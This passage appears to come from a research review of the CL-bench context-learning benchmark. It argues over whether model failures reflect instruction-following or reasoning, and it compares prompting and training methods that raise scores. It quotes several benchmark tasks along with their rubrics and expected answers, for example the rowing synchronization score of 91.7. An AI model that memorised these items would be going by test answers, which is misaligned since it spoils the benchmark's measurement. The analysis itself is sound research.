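Five of these subtypes are instruction-following in the usual sense: exclusions, order, structure, exact phrases and tone. Together they make up 22.7% of all rubrics, almost the same share as content requirements. GPT-5.1 met 74.5% of them, compared with 73.4% of the content requirements. But some of these rules are substantive. An ordering rule may concern the steps for assembling a machine, and an exclusion may keep dairy out of a recipe for someone with an allergy.

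The claim that CL-bench mostly tests instruction-following depends heavily on the largest rubric subtype, which covers validation and edge cases. These rubrics concern what the model must check and how it must handle special circumstances.

### One rubric, two readings

In one task, the model analyzes how well a rowing crew keeps time. The context defines a synchronization score, with times in milliseconds:

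score = 100 − 0.5 × average offset − 0.3 × average variation − 5 × number of outliers

The context also includes a rule that poor timing reduces the crew's efficiency only if the score is below 90. An answer fails one rubric if it uses the wrong formula or threshold to calculate the efficiency loss.

This looks like instruction-following, because the context states the rule outright. If the score is 90 or more, the model has to report no loss, even if its training on rowing suggests otherwise.

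But the model first has to know the score, which takes several steps of reasoning. It must find each rower's timing in the data, measure it against the first seat, average the results and count the outliers. An answer that met all 21 of the task's rubrics calculated

100 − 0.5 × 15.9 − 0.3 × 1.3 − 5 × 0 = 91.7

and therefore reported no loss.

GPT-5.1's ordinary answer gave a score of 87 and a loss of 0.9%. Zhong and colleagues say it failed because it ignored the threshold of 90. However, 87 is below 90, so a model that respected the threshold would also have reported a loss. The earliest visible mistake is the score. The answer then failed two more rubrics, on the time lost in a race and the power wasted, because the model calculated both from the 0.9%.

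A model that calculated 92 and still reported a loss would have broken the rule, while one that reported a loss after miscalculating the result as 87 may have followed it, but both fail the same rubric. The rubric arguably belongs under content anyway, since the verdict depends on which number is in the answer.

Other special cases involve no calculation. In the manufacturing task, the context says that if the right wrench is missing, the worker should use the next size up and apply extra torque. GPT-5.1 suggested the larger wrench but left out the extra torque. That omission is much closer to a failure to follow an instruction. A category that contains both rubrics can't show which ability a model lacks.

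### Are the requirements arbitrary?

If the rubrics mostly reflected the experts' personal tastes, low scores would say little about either ability. Zhong and colleagues checked this by looking for the source of each specification requirement in the task or its context:

| Source | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| The context states it directly | 71.6% |
| A checking procedure or required structure implies it | 21.1% |
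| A worked example implies it | 2.0% |
| A repeated convention implies it | 0.8% |
| The rubric is too short to judge | 4.1% |
| No source | 0.4% |

In total, 95.5% of CL-bench's requirements are traceable, and annotators who checked a sample of 100 found a rate at least as high. This is good evidence that the requirements are not arbitrary. Only 23.3% can be inferred from the user's request alone, whereas tests such as IFEval put their requirements in the request.

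The difference is smaller if many of these requirements come from the system prompt. A developer's instruction to answer in bullet points is an ordinary instruction, even if the user never repeats it, whereas a manual's rule for handling a missing event number is closer to new knowledge. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many requirements come from each source.

A requirement can also be traceable to the context without applying to the request. In one task, the data are sentences about a person pushing large boxes, and the user asks, "What can be inferred from this dataset?" The system prompt says to answer in JSON, a structured data format, unless the user explicitly asks for something else. Bold headings and numbered lists are only for users who want a plain explanation. Doubao 1.6 answered in JSON and failed because the rubrics require plain text with bold headings.

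The rule about headings is in the context, so these rubrics would probably pass a traceability check. But the user never explicitly asked for a plain explanation, and JSON seems the more natural choice. Doubao would have failed anyway because it also left out some required findings, but a model that found everything and kept to the default format would have failed too.

The traceability check covered only specification requirements, but some content requirements also go beyond the user's request and the system prompt's instructions. In the task about Ontario's elevator regulation, the user asks only for a corporation's name, yet one rubric requires the answer to distinguish the corporation's duties from those of "the director". The regulation supplies the facts for this comparison, but the answer must stay under 150 words.

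Such cases are probably a minority, but they matter because scoring is strict. The 0.4% of specifications with no source amount to 70 rubrics. If each belonged to a different task, 3.7% of the benchmark's tasks would contain a requirement that a model could meet only by luck.

### Are specifications the bottleneck?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to acquire specifications. If so, GPT-5.1 should have met a smaller share of the specification requirements than of the content requirements, but it met a slightly larger share (76.7% versus 73.4%).

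The comparison is imperfect because some specifications are very easy to meet. In one task that Kimi K2 solved, the model sets up a simulation of the world's gallium supply from a research article. Only two of the 14 rubrics require a specific figure from the article. One forbids revealing the system prompt, which few models would do unasked. Another requires a particular error message if data are missing, which a model can pass by default when nothing is missing. Rubrics like these raise the pass rate for specifications without showing that the model learned anything.

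The main evidence for the bottleneck comes from the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by exactly one rubric. Zhong and colleagues report that 75.3% of those rubrics were specifications. Whether that is unusually high depends on how they treated the ambiguous ones. The second row of this table follows from the published pass rates:

| Specifications as a share of | Ambiguous rubrics included | Ambiguous rubrics left out |
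|---|---|---|
| All rubrics | 55.4% | 71.0% |
| All the rubrics GPT-5.1 missed | about 54% | about 68% |

The paper doesn't state which comparison applies. Its chart of the near misses has a category for unclassified rubrics, which suggests that the 75.3% is a share of all 281. But no whole number of rubrics out of 281 gives 75.3%, since 211 is 75.1% and 212 is 75.4%. The figure could be 165 out of 219 if the ambiguous rubrics were left out, or it could be an average over several runs.

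Specifications are heavily overrepresented among the near misses if the baseline is 55.4%, but if it is 71.0%, the excess is only about 4 points, which is within the margin of error for roughly 220 rubrics.

Even a large excess wouldn't prove that specifications are harder, because near misses include only answers that fail a single rubric. A missing flag usually fails one rubric, but a wrong number often fails several, as it did in the rowing task. Answers with a wrong number are therefore less likely to be among the 281 near misses, however common they are.

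Specifications may still cause more failed tasks, simply because there are more of them. An average task has 9.2 specification requirements and 3.8 content requirements. If GPT-5.1 met each one independently at its average rate, it would meet all of one kind on this share of tasks:

specifications: 0.767^9.2 = 9%

content: 0.734^3.8 = 31%

The real shares are higher because failures cluster, but the direction is probably right. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Zhong and colleagues make. Specifications are a bottleneck because there are many of them, but nothing so far shows that they are harder for models to learn than facts.

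Jin and colleagues' breakdown for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B also fits poorly with a pure instruction-following account. They grouped rubrics into five types and averaged the failure rates over tasks:

| Requirement type | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Calculation, verification and standards | 31.9% |
| Format and wording | 26.0% |
| Style, audience and persona | 24.8% |
| Procedure and coordination | 24.7% |
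| Conditional rules | 20.4% |

They take their results as a sign that many failures come from the context's structured requirements rather than isolated reasoning errors. But models failed most often on the type that includes calculation. That type also includes verification and standards, so the table doesn't show the failure rate for arithmetic alone. Models failed least often on conditional rules, and GPT-5.1 similarly did best on validation and edge cases. This may be partly because a model passes a conditional rule by default when its condition doesn't arise.

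### Requirements missing from the request

The four models that Qi and colleagues tested on *CL-bench Life* met explicit requirements more often than implicit ones, by nearly 14 points. The wording of the explicit requirements mostly appears in the final request. The gap between specification and content on CL-bench was 3 points.

This suggests that where a requirement appears may matter more than what type it is. In the chess task, for example, a model only had to heed an earlier remark to avoid algebraic notation, which took no skill at chess.

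The measure is crude, however, and Qi and colleagues call it a "lexical proxy". A program picks out a rubric's words of five or more letters, along with any names, figures and quotations, and checks only how many of them also appear in the request. A rubric that contains the answer, such as the one requiring the name of a dinner's organizer, therefore usually counts as implicit, because the request doesn't contain the answer.

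Conversely, a rubric classed as explicit may still require reasoning. If a user asks for every purchase above $50 in March and a rubric repeats those words, the rubric counts as explicit, but meeting it could mean checking hundreds of transactions. The two pass rates therefore do not measure instruction-following and reasoning separately.

For the same reason, Qi and colleagues' finding that 82% of rubrics are implicit doesn't confirm Zhong and colleagues' finding that 76.7% of specifications can't be inferred from the request. The first figure covers all types of rubric and is based on counting shared words, while the second covers only specifications and is based on judging what a reader could infer.

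Another result from Qi and colleagues suggests that models sometimes identify what the user wants, such as a monthly total, but calculate it wrongly. Even with their method for identifying the user's needs before answering, the four models met 71.4% of rubrics that mention numbers or counts, compared with 79.2% of the others. These rubrics make up 71% of the requirements for activity records but at most 41% in the other two categories.

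### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The easiest test would reuse the models' existing answers. CL-bench's judge already gives a verdict on every rubric, so researchers could calculate one solving rate from the content requirements and another from the specifications. Removing any rubrics makes a task easier to pass, so they would also need to calculate the rate with the same number of rubrics removed at random. If dropping specifications raised the solving rate much more than dropping random rubrics, specifications would be causing more than their share of failures.

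A second test would copy a rule, unchanged, from page 30 of a manual, for example, into the user's request and compare the model's answers with and without the copy. A large improvement would mean that the model had failed to find the rule or to identify it as relevant. If the model still failed, the problem would be interpreting the rule or carrying it out. The test should include substantive rules, such as a tax threshold, as well as formatting rules, because a model can miss either kind.

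For edge cases, the experimenter could supply the intermediate result, such as a synchronization score of 92 in the rowing task. If the model then reported no efficiency loss, it would have understood the rule and failed earlier because of the calculation. If it still reported a loss, it would have misread or ignored the threshold. Questions about the rule before the task, like those in *ICLWorld*, could help to show which.

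Comparing more models could show whether reasoning and instruction-following are distinct abilities. If they are, pass rates on specifications should correlate with scores on tests such as IFEval, and pass rates on content with scores on reasoning tests. This would require many more than ten models, including weak ones, and a revised classification that moves rubrics like the rowing calculation out of the specification group. If both pass rates rose and fell together across all the models, CL-bench would be measuring something more general than reasoning or instruction-following.

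## Which interventions raise the scores, and what does that show?

If models fail because they miss requirements in the context, making them list the requirements first should raise their scores. If they identify the requirements but don't meet them, checking the finished answer should help more. Five methods allow a rough test of these explanations.

Four of the five methods leave the model's weights unchanged. PSCI (Zhong and colleagues) has the model list the requirements before it answers. ContextGuard (Jin and colleagues) has it revise an answer while protecting the parts it considers right. QERA (Qi and colleagues) turns the request into questions about the context. Ctx2Skill (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *From Context to Skills*) has the model practice on each context and write notes for later use. The fifth method (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Context-CoT*) trains the model on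 synthetic examples.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSCI | CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Ctx2Skill | CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| ContextGuard | CL-bench | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Context-CoT | CL-bench | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| QERA | *CL-bench Life* | Average of four 2026 models | 14.6% | 21.0% |

The table isn't a ranking, because the teams used different models, settings and judges.

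### Listing the requirements first

PSCI stands for "private specification-contract induction". Before answering, the model reads the context and the task and lists the requirements, typically 10 to 20 for a complex task. It then writes an answer with the list in view, checks the answer against each item by quoting the words that meet it, and fixes whatever failed.

In the manufacturing task, GPT-5.1's ordinary answer met 10 of the 19 rubrics and left out the extra torque. With PSCI, the model first wrote 24 requirements, including the extra torque, and its new answer met all 19 rubrics.

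The model never sees the rubrics of the task it is working on, but one of the prompts that produce the list includes ten rubric-style examples from other tasks, which show the model the kinds of things CL-bench's graders check. PSCI scored 28.1% with these examples and 26.7% without them, so they seem to explain only part of the gain.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the parts of PSCI separately on GPT-5.1:

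| | No list | List written first |
|---|---|---|
| No checking or repair | 22.6% | 26.1% |
| Checking and repair | 24.3% | 28.1% |

The list added 3.5 points without checking and repair, and 3.8 with them. Checking and repair added 1.8 points without the list and 2.1 with it. The two parts therefore contributed almost independently, and checking was only slightly more effective when there was a list to check against.

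Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, made most of its gain after the first draft. The list alone raised its score from 16.1% to 18.4%, and checking and repair raised it to 22.3%. Qwen3.5-27B was more like GPT-5.1, going from 14.1% to 17.4% with the list and to 19.4% with the full method.

### Is it the list or the extra work?

PSCI generates almost five times as many tokens as a direct answer, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Zhong and colleagues tested this with two controls that used slightly more tokens than PSCI. Majority voting over several attempts scored 24.1%, and having the model reflect on its answer scored 23.0%. Critique without a list scored 22.7%, about the same as direct answering.

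The content of the list matters too. When GPT-5.1 received a list written for another task, its score fell to 19.8%, which shows that a list doesn't help merely by making the model more careful. But a wrong list can also mislead the model, so a generic list is a fairer control. With a generic list, GPT-5.1 scored 23.8%. This improvement was about a third of the gain from a list written for the task, so most of the benefit seems to come from the specific requirements.

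In another test, the model wrote the list only after it had drafted an answer, then checked and repaired the draft. This method scored 23.7%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the list has to shape the answer from the start, because repair can't easily reorganize a finished draft. That is plausible, but PSCI's repair prompt also includes instructions to make local changes and keep the existing structure. The score might have been higher if the model had been free to start again.

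The gains only modestly support the idea that models mainly miss specifications. With PSCI, GPT-5.1 met 82.1% of the specification requirements, up from 76.7%, and 77.5% of the content requirements, up from 73.4%. The increase was larger for specifications (5.4 points compared with 4.1), but the list clearly helped with facts and conclusions too.

### On the list but not in the answer

Zhong and colleagues also used PSCI to check whether the model knew about the requirements it failed to meet. They compared the model's own lists with the real rubrics, leaving out the ambiguous ones, and report that the lists covered 83% of the rubrics PSCI still failed. They conclude that the main remaining problem is carrying out requirements rather than discovering them.

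"Covered" includes partial coverage, though, and their published pass rates make it possible to separate the two. The last column multiplies each group's share of the rubrics by its failure rate, then divides by the total:

| Coverage by the model's list | Share of rubrics | Pass rate | Share of remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.8% | 88.8% | 37% |
| Partial | 33.4% | 75.2% | 46% |
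| None | 5.3% | 48.7% | 15% |
| Contradicted | 0.5% | 25.4% | 2% |

More than half of the 83% therefore comes from partial coverage. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a list that says to log all sequence gaps but doesn't mention the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning". If the answer then lacks the flag, the model has left out a detail it never listed, rather than failing to carry out a requirement it had identified. Only the 37% are clear cases of the second kind of failure, and the true share probably lies between 37% and 83%.

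Even the 37% includes some errors that aren't failures to follow instructions. The prompt tells the model to keep computed results out of the list, so an item might say that the answer must report a synchronization score, and the model might follow it but get the arithmetic wrong. Some of these failures must also be mistakes by the judge.

Still, the result suggests that models don't fail simply because they miss what the context requires. Only about 15% of the remaining failures involved requirements entirely missing from the list. Similarly, most of the *ICLWorld* agents had understood the rules they failed to follow.

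### The twelve methods that didn't help

Zhong and colleagues also tested twelve existing methods with GPT-5.1. Seven retrieve or reorganize parts of the context, two have the model correct itself, and three have it write its own checks. Their scores ranged from 19.0% to 23.3%, and none beat direct answering by more than 0.8 points. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that access to the content isn't the main problem.

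The twelve scores seem to come from a subset of the benchmark, although the appendix states that every method ran three times on all 1,899 tasks and mentions no smaller sample. All twelve end in .00, .33 or .67, as they would if each were a fraction of 300 tasks. For example, 20.67% is 62 out of 300. Only about 3% of scores on the full benchmark would end this way by chance, so it is practically impossible that all twelve would.

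The scores by category fit the same pattern. Forty-six of the 48 match whole numbers of tasks in groups of 108, 89, 70 and 33, which add up to 300. The scores for direct answering and PSCI instead fit groups of 663, 564, 470 and 198, which add up to 1,895, nearly the whole benchmark.

If the twelve methods did run on 300 tasks, a score of 22% has a margin of error of about ±4.7 points. A method that improved GPT-5.1's score by 3 points could easily have shown no gain. If all twelve used the same 300 tasks, an unusually hard sample would have lowered all their scores. The direct score on those tasks would show whether the sample was unusually hard, but the paper doesn't give it.

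Other details make the comparison look unreliable. The category scores for RankGPT, which reorders passages by relevance, imply an overall score of about 18.3%, but the paper reports 22.33%. TICK/STICK, a checklist method, scores 23% in one table and 24% in another. Agentic Rubrics, in which the model writes a checklist from the task and context and then answers with it, scored 20.3%. PSCI's list without the examples or the later check is nearly the same method, yet it scored 25.0%.

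Several of the PSCI controls, including critique without a list and the list written after the answer, have scores that follow the same pattern. They differ from PSCI by about 5 points, which is close to the margin of error. The wrong list, the generic list and the two controls with extra computation don't fit the pattern, so they are stronger evidence.

Even with a full sample, results from the retrieval methods would be weak evidence of whether models fail to find the relevant rules. GPT-5.1 could already read each context in full, and searching by similarity to the request tends to miss relevant rules that don't resemble it.

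### Repairing an answer without breaking it

Under strict scoring, a revision that fixes one requirement and breaks another gains nothing. ContextGuard tries to prevent such revisions. The model is reminded to reread the instructions, drafts an answer, and then sorts the draft into four groups: requirements it has met, facts it has used correctly, things it may have missed, and things that may be wrong. It is told to revise only the last two groups. If the revision is much shorter than the draft or has lost material from the first two, the system keeps the draft.

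ContextGuard raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 9.64% to 13.85%, compared with 10.48% for ordinary self-revision, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its answer. The larger Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10.43% to 15.80% with ContextGuard. Jin and colleagues also tested ContextGuard without the instruction to protect the first two groups. The table compares each version with the model's ordinary answers, which solved 183 tasks. The number of solved tasks that ordinary self-revision broke is calculated from the other published figures for that method.

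| Method | Newly solved | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-revision | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| ContextGuard without protection | 108 | 88 | 20 |
| ContextGuard | 140 | 60 | 80 |

Protection made a large difference within ContextGuard, but the full method still broke slightly more tasks than ordinary self-revision. Its advantage over self-revision therefore came entirely from fixing more tasks. ContextGuard also broke a third of the tasks that the model had originally solved. Some of these failures came from its initial draft rather than its revisions, because ContextGuard starts from a new draft that may differ from the model's ordinary answer.

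Protection has a much smaller effect when measured by rubrics met than by tasks solved. The full method met only about 66 more of the 31,607 rubrics than the version without protection, yet it solved 60 more tasks. The extra rubrics must therefore have been mostly in answers that were missing only one. Strict scoring makes this possible, but a result that depends on so few rubrics may not hold up with a different judge or model.

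Removing the reminder, which repeats the instructions and the request near the end of the prompt, lowered the score by about 1.6 points, to 12.22%. Removing the extra checks for each type of task instead lowered it to 12.84%. ContextGuard chooses these checks using CL-bench's own category labels, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply.

### Asking questions about the context

QERA begins with a checklist of what the user wants, including rules from earlier in the conversation. It adds questions about what the model must look up, list, count, calculate or judge. A program deletes items that the user's words don't support. The model is given the full conversation and these questions and writes an answer. It then goes through the questions again, quoting evidence, and corrects the answer.

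QERA raised the scores of all four models that Qi and colleagues tested on *CL-bench Life*. Grok 4.7 gained the most, rising from 17.5% to 28.4%. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 also solved the chess task with QERA, because their checklists included the user's earlier remark about algebraic notation.

Nearly all of the improvement was on implicit requirements, where the share met rose from 67.4% to 74.0%. The share of explicit requirements met rose by at most 1.4 points. This fits the idea that models overlook requirements that a request doesn't state, although the measure of what is implicit is crude.

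To find out which steps mattered, Qi and colleagues added them one at a time to GPT-6-Luna:

| Version | Tasks solved | Rubrics met | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.1% | 67.1% | 24,000 |
| With general advice | 17.0% | 70.9% | 27,000 |
| With the checklist too | 16.8% | 72.0% | 55,000 |
| With the questions too | 18.8% | 72.5% | 56,000 |
| With checking and repair too | 16.5% | 73.2% | 123,000 |

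The general advice is the same for every task. The model should read everything relevant, including later corrections, include every item that qualifies, give specifics, commit to a verdict and show the figures behind any total. With this advice alone, the model solved slightly more tasks than with the full method, using 3,000 extra tokens. The advice contains no information about the particular context, so much of this model's gain came from better general habits, not from discovering particular requirements.

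That differs from CL-bench, where a generic list helped much less than a specific one. This may be because everyday records contain fewer unusual rules, and a reminder to count every transaction or use the latest version of a plan applies to many of them. The advice may also suit this benchmark's rubrics especially well.

Checking afterward used more than half of the tokens but didn't increase the solving rate, which changed by −0.6 points across all four models, within the margin of error. It slightly improved answers that involved numbers. With PSCI on CL-bench, checking added 2 to 4 points, perhaps because a model can detect a missing label or a misplaced step more easily than a misreading of a long chat.

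### Practicing on the context

Ctx2Skill prepares the model for a context before it gets any real tasks. One copy of the model writes five practice tasks with rubrics, another attempts them, and a judge grades the answers. Other copies study the failures and write notes on the rules and procedures the second copy missed. They also write notes to help the first copy set harder tasks. After five rounds, the system tests the notes from every round on a few easy and hard practice tasks and keeps the best set.

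GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%, and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Notes that a model wrote in a single reading, without practice, added only about 1 point. Practice therefore seems to reveal requirements that the model leaves out of its notes when it only reads.

More practice didn't help, however. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with notes from the first round and 14.7% with notes from the fifth. Si and colleagues attribute the decline to increasingly extreme practice tasks, so that the notes end up covering odd cases.

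They also swapped notes between models to separate the quality of the notes from the ability to use them. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with GPT-5.1's notes and 16.5% with its own. The stronger model's notes didn't help it, so its remaining failures probably come mostly from trouble applying the knowledge. GPT-5.1 scored 23.1% with GPT-4.1's notes and 25.8% with its own, so the quality of the notes did matter for the stronger model.

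GPT-5.1, which is also CL-bench's judge, graded the practice answers for every model, although Si and colleagues say the method needs no external feedback. GPT-4.1's notes therefore benefited from a stronger model's judgments, and all the notes may partly reflect how GPT-5.1 grades.

### Training on synthetic examples

Context-CoT tests whether a model can learn to use context in general. The training set has 4,179 questions on 705 synthetic contexts, none of them from CL-bench. For each question, stronger models wrote reasoning that first extracted the relevant rules and then applied them. They weren't given the reference answer, but if an attempt failed, they were given one of the rubrics it had missed and tried again. The team then selected the reasoning that best suited the smaller model they were training.

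Context-CoT training raised Qwen3.5-4B from 9.06% to 12.85% and Llama3.2-3B from 3.04% to 7.57%. Training Qwen3.5-4B on the answers alone raised it only to 9.32%. Training it on reasoning by a teacher that had seen the answers lowered its score to 8.59%, perhaps because such reasoning justifies a known answer instead of deriving it from the context. The choice of teacher may also have affected that last comparison, because the control used only DeepSeek-R1 while Context-CoT used several models.

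The contexts in CL-bench were new to the trained models, so the gain suggests that small models can learn to use unfamiliar material better without learning the material itself. The size of the gain is less certain. The paper reports 3.8 points, but in a direct comparison, the trained Qwen3.5-4B solved 143 tasks that the original had failed and failed 83 that the original had solved, for a net gain of 60 tasks, or 3.2 points.

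### Costs and comparisons

The useful figure in each paper is the gain over its own baseline, because baselines differ between papers even for the same model. GPT-5.1 scored 21.1% at default reasoning effort in Si and colleagues' tests, 22.6% at medium effort in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and 23.7% at high effort in the original results. That 2.6-point range is more than half the size of Ctx2Skill's gain. ContextGuard also used a different judge.

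Qi and colleagues provide the best direct comparison, because they ran several methods on the same four models with the same judge. It also includes CCA, which converts the context into rules and writes programs to check the answer against them. The last column divides the extra tokens by the increase in the solving rate:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Extra tokens per additional task solved |
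|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14.6% | 25,000 | |
| CCA | 18.1% | 93,000 | 1.9 million |
| PSCI | 18.2% | 150,000 | 3.5 million |
| Ctx2Skill | 17.5% | 2.8 million | 96 million |
| QERA | 21.0% | 123,000 | 1.5 million |

The three rival methods scored within 0.7 points of each other, and all scored higher than direct answering. PSCI's 3.6-point gain is useful confirmation because an outside team measured it on a different benchmark, though the gain on GPT-6-Luna was under 1 point. QERA's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran the comparison. They also had to rebuild PSCI from its published prompts, using examples from CL-bench that may suit everyday records less well.

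The comparison understates how efficient Ctx2Skill can be, because each context in *CL-bench Life* has only one task and the practice therefore serves a single answer. On CL-bench, the practice on each context would serve an average of 3.8 tasks, and a company that asks thousands of questions about one manual would need to run the practice only once.
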